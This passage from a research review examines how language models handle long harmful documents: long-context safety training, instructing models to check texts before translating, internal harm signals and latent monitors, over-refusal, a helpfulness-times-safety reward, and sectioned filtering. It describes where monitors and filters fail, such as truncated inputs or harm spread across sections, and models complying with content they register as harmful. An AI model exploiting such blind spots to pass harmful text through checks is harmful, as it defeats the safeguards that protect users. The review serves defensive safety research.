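Huang, Liu and colleagues used much longer training examples. Their training set has about 17,000 examples averaging 40,900 tokens, each with a safe response to a question about a long text. They trained six small open models on it and tested them with the multiple-choice questions described earlier.

The share of questions on which the models chose the safe answer rose by 3 to 15 points, about 8 on average. Average scores on general tests of long-document work did not fall, but those tests do not show whether the models became more likely to refuse harmless texts on sensitive subjects.

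Almost all of the improvement was on the five tasks missing from the training data. In the published scores, the six models gained an average of about 12 points on those tasks and only about 1 point on the tasks they had trained on. This is an encouraging sign that safety training can carry over to new tasks, but it is hard to explain, because training usually helps most with familiar tasks.

Huang, Liu and colleagues also tested whether the long texts were necessary. They trained two models on the same questions and answers without the texts, and added ordinary long-document training to make up for the lost length.

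| Training data, with ordinary long-document data added | Llama 3.1 8B, safe answers | Qwen2.5 7B, safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| hh-rlhf | 44.7% | 52.3% |
| BeaverTails | 46.4% | 50.8% |
| Their questions and answers without the long texts | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| Their questions and answers with the long texts | 54.5% | 63.7% |

They conclude that safety training on short texts does not automatically make a model safe with long ones, and the results for hh-rlhf and BeaverTails support this. But their own data without the long texts still produced nearly two-thirds of the full improvement for both models. The content of the examples may therefore matter more than their length. That would help developers, because short examples are much cheaper to make and train on.

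The results provide less evidence about translating or summarising a harmful document, because only one of the eight training tasks used material that was harmful throughout and the test was multiple-choice.

### Asking a model to check first

A developer can also try to change the model's behaviour without training it. In the experiment with 94 hateful texts described earlier, Chu and colleagues told models to check each text before translating it. This sharply reduced harmful translations, from 100% to 27.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

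When the models were told not to check, GPT-4 Turbo's harmful response rate rose by 23 percentage points, which suggests that it normally does some checking of its own. Most of the other models behaved almost as they had with the ordinary instruction.

When models checked for harmful content, each one acted in line with its own verdict more than 93.5% of the time. Chu and colleagues argue that models can recognise harmful content but often don't check for it. If so, training would mainly need to make them check more often, rather than teach them what harm looks like.

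The training results of Huang, Liu and colleagues suggest something similar. Across their six models, training raised the share of answers that recognised the danger by an average of about 4 percentage points and the share of safe answers by about 8. At least half of the improvement in safe answers must therefore have come from models responding better to dangers they could already recognise.

Some evidence also comes from models' internal activity as they process requests. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that found separate signals for whether a request was harmful and whether the model would refuse it. These signals could disagree, so that a model complied with a request it had registered as harmful or refused one it had registered as harmless. If the same is true of documents, some models may detect the harm in a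 fraud guide without being told to check for it, and still translate it.

But these internal signals may reveal little that a model's behaviour does not. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found that monitors reading these signals did no better than the models' own responses at the same false alarm rate. It also cites a study by Karne in which monitors and filters flagged refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. Karne attributes this to explicit harm being easier for models, monitors and filters alike to detect. A monitor could therefore miss the same subtly harmful documents that the model does.

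Match rates in the safety-check experiment were high, but the experiment had no benign control documents, so a model that called every text harmful and refused it would have matched perfectly.

A better experiment would add 94 harmless texts that resemble the hateful ones, such as news reports about racist attacks or history lessons that quote propaganda. The check stopped GPT-3.5 Turbo from producing harmful output for 68 of the hateful texts. If it also made the model refuse 60 of the harmless ones, it would be almost useless to a newspaper's translator. If the model refused only five, there would be much stronger evidence that it can recognise harm. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design for short prompts, pairing each of 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic.

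The experiment should also cover other kinds of harm, since models were already more cautious with hate than with graphic violence or sexual content. It should test the check separately from the part of the instruction that told the models to think and answer step by step, since that part might have made them more careful by itself.

### What should training reward?

Developers have to decide what they want a model to do before training it, and researchers have chosen opposite goals for translation. Fu and colleagues treat translating a harmful document as a mistake to correct, while Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, consider translation a legitimate task and count refusing to translate sensitive text as over-refusal. One of their examples is a request to translate into French a question about making chlorine gas.

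Their texts are mostly single sentences, and translating a question about chlorine gas reveals much less than translating instructions for making it. The two goals are therefore compatible if a model considers how much useful detail the text contains. But a model won't learn to do this from training data that labels every sensitive translation the same way, whether as a task to complete or one to refuse.

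Maskey and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity during over-refusals differed from task to task, while its activity during refusals of harmful requests was much the same across tasks. Changing the general refusal signal weakened justified refusals more than mistaken ones. An adjustment for each task removed the over-refusals with less damage. To reduce over-refusal in translation, developers may therefore need translation examples, since sentiment analysis examples may not be enough.

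OpenAI's safe-completion training avoids a fixed choice between complying and refusing. It scores each response for safety (s) and helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1, and multiplies the two:

reward = h × s

If a user asks for a summary of the tax fraud guide, a detailed summary might score 1.0 for helpfulness but 0.1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.1. A bare refusal might score 0.2 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, giving a reward of 0.2. A summary that explains the kind of fraud but omits the steps might score 0.7 and 1.0, giving a reward of 0.7. These scores are invented, but they illustrate why the method favours a useful response that leaves out the dangerous details.

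This suits summarising better than translating, because a translation that leaves out the dangerous details is incomplete.

OpenAI compared the two kinds of training on otherwise matching models, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training led to safer responses when a request could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. When the purpose was clearly malicious, the two kinds of training were about equally safe. OpenAI did not report separate results for harmful documents with ordinary instructions.

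The outcome for documents would also depend on the rules used to score safety. Under OpenAI's published rules, a faithful translation of text the user supplied might score well.

### Filters for long documents

Filters screen text before it reaches the model, without changing the model. A filter that reads a long document whole generally misses harmful passages that it would catch if it read the document in sections.

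Chen and colleagues tested a method in which a filter first screens the whole text. If it finds nothing, it usually screens the text again in sections and flags the document if even one section looks suspicious. Across six filters, the average F1 score rose from 65 to 82 out of 100. F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a filter catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Filters that already handled long texts well improved only slightly. The longest texts took about three times as much processing.

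The false alarm rate rose from 17% to 29%, because each extra section is another chance for a mistake. When Chen and colleagues divided harmless texts of about 32,000 words into 64 sections, the filters flagged 35% of them, compared with 14% of short texts that fit in one section. An error rate of 0.4% for each additional section would account for that rise. Real documents would probably cause more false alarms, because Chen and colleagues removed any filler passages that a group of filters classified as unsafe.

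False alarms are much less common for documents of about 1,000 words, which is close to the average length of the documents the attacks produced. The filters flagged 17% of harmless texts when they were split into two sections and 31% when they were split into 16 shorter ones. A developer screening documents of this length should therefore probably use a few large sections.

Chu and colleagues tested filtering in sections of up to 300 words on hateful texts surrounded by news articles. With the first version of Llama Guard, some models still produced harmful translations of about a third of the texts. With Llama Guard 3, the rate was at most 3.2% for any of the nine models, and with OpenAI's Moderation API it was at most 1.1%. The comparison favours the Moderation API, though, because it was also used to select the hateful texts. Chu and colleagues did not report how many harmless documents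 the filters blocked.

Some filters have simpler problems with length. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examined a filter that compares a model's internal activity on a new text with its activity on stored examples. The filter became less accurate on long inputs, partly because the stored examples differed from them in length. In one test, which checked answers against a source passage, a 256-token limit cut off the question and the answer in every input longer than 1,000 tokens. A filter with that limit would process only about a sixth of an average document produced by the attacks, and would miss a threat that first appears on the second page of a letter.

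A filter that reads a text in sections can miss harm that is visible only when several parts are connected. *AprielGuard* (2025), which describes a filter for long inputs, tests for such cases and for deceptive intentions that emerge gradually. Screening the whole text as well as its sections helps only if the filter can follow a long text. Lu and colleagues suggest training a specialised safety detector for long texts, but leave this to future work.

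Even an accurate filter can't determine whether a model should fulfil a request. If it screens only the document, it will block a moderator who wants a one-word label as well as a criminal who wants more detailed instructions. A filter on the model's output could allow the label and block the instructions, but it would treat a translation for a defence lawyer the same as one for someone planning a fraud, because the text would be identical.
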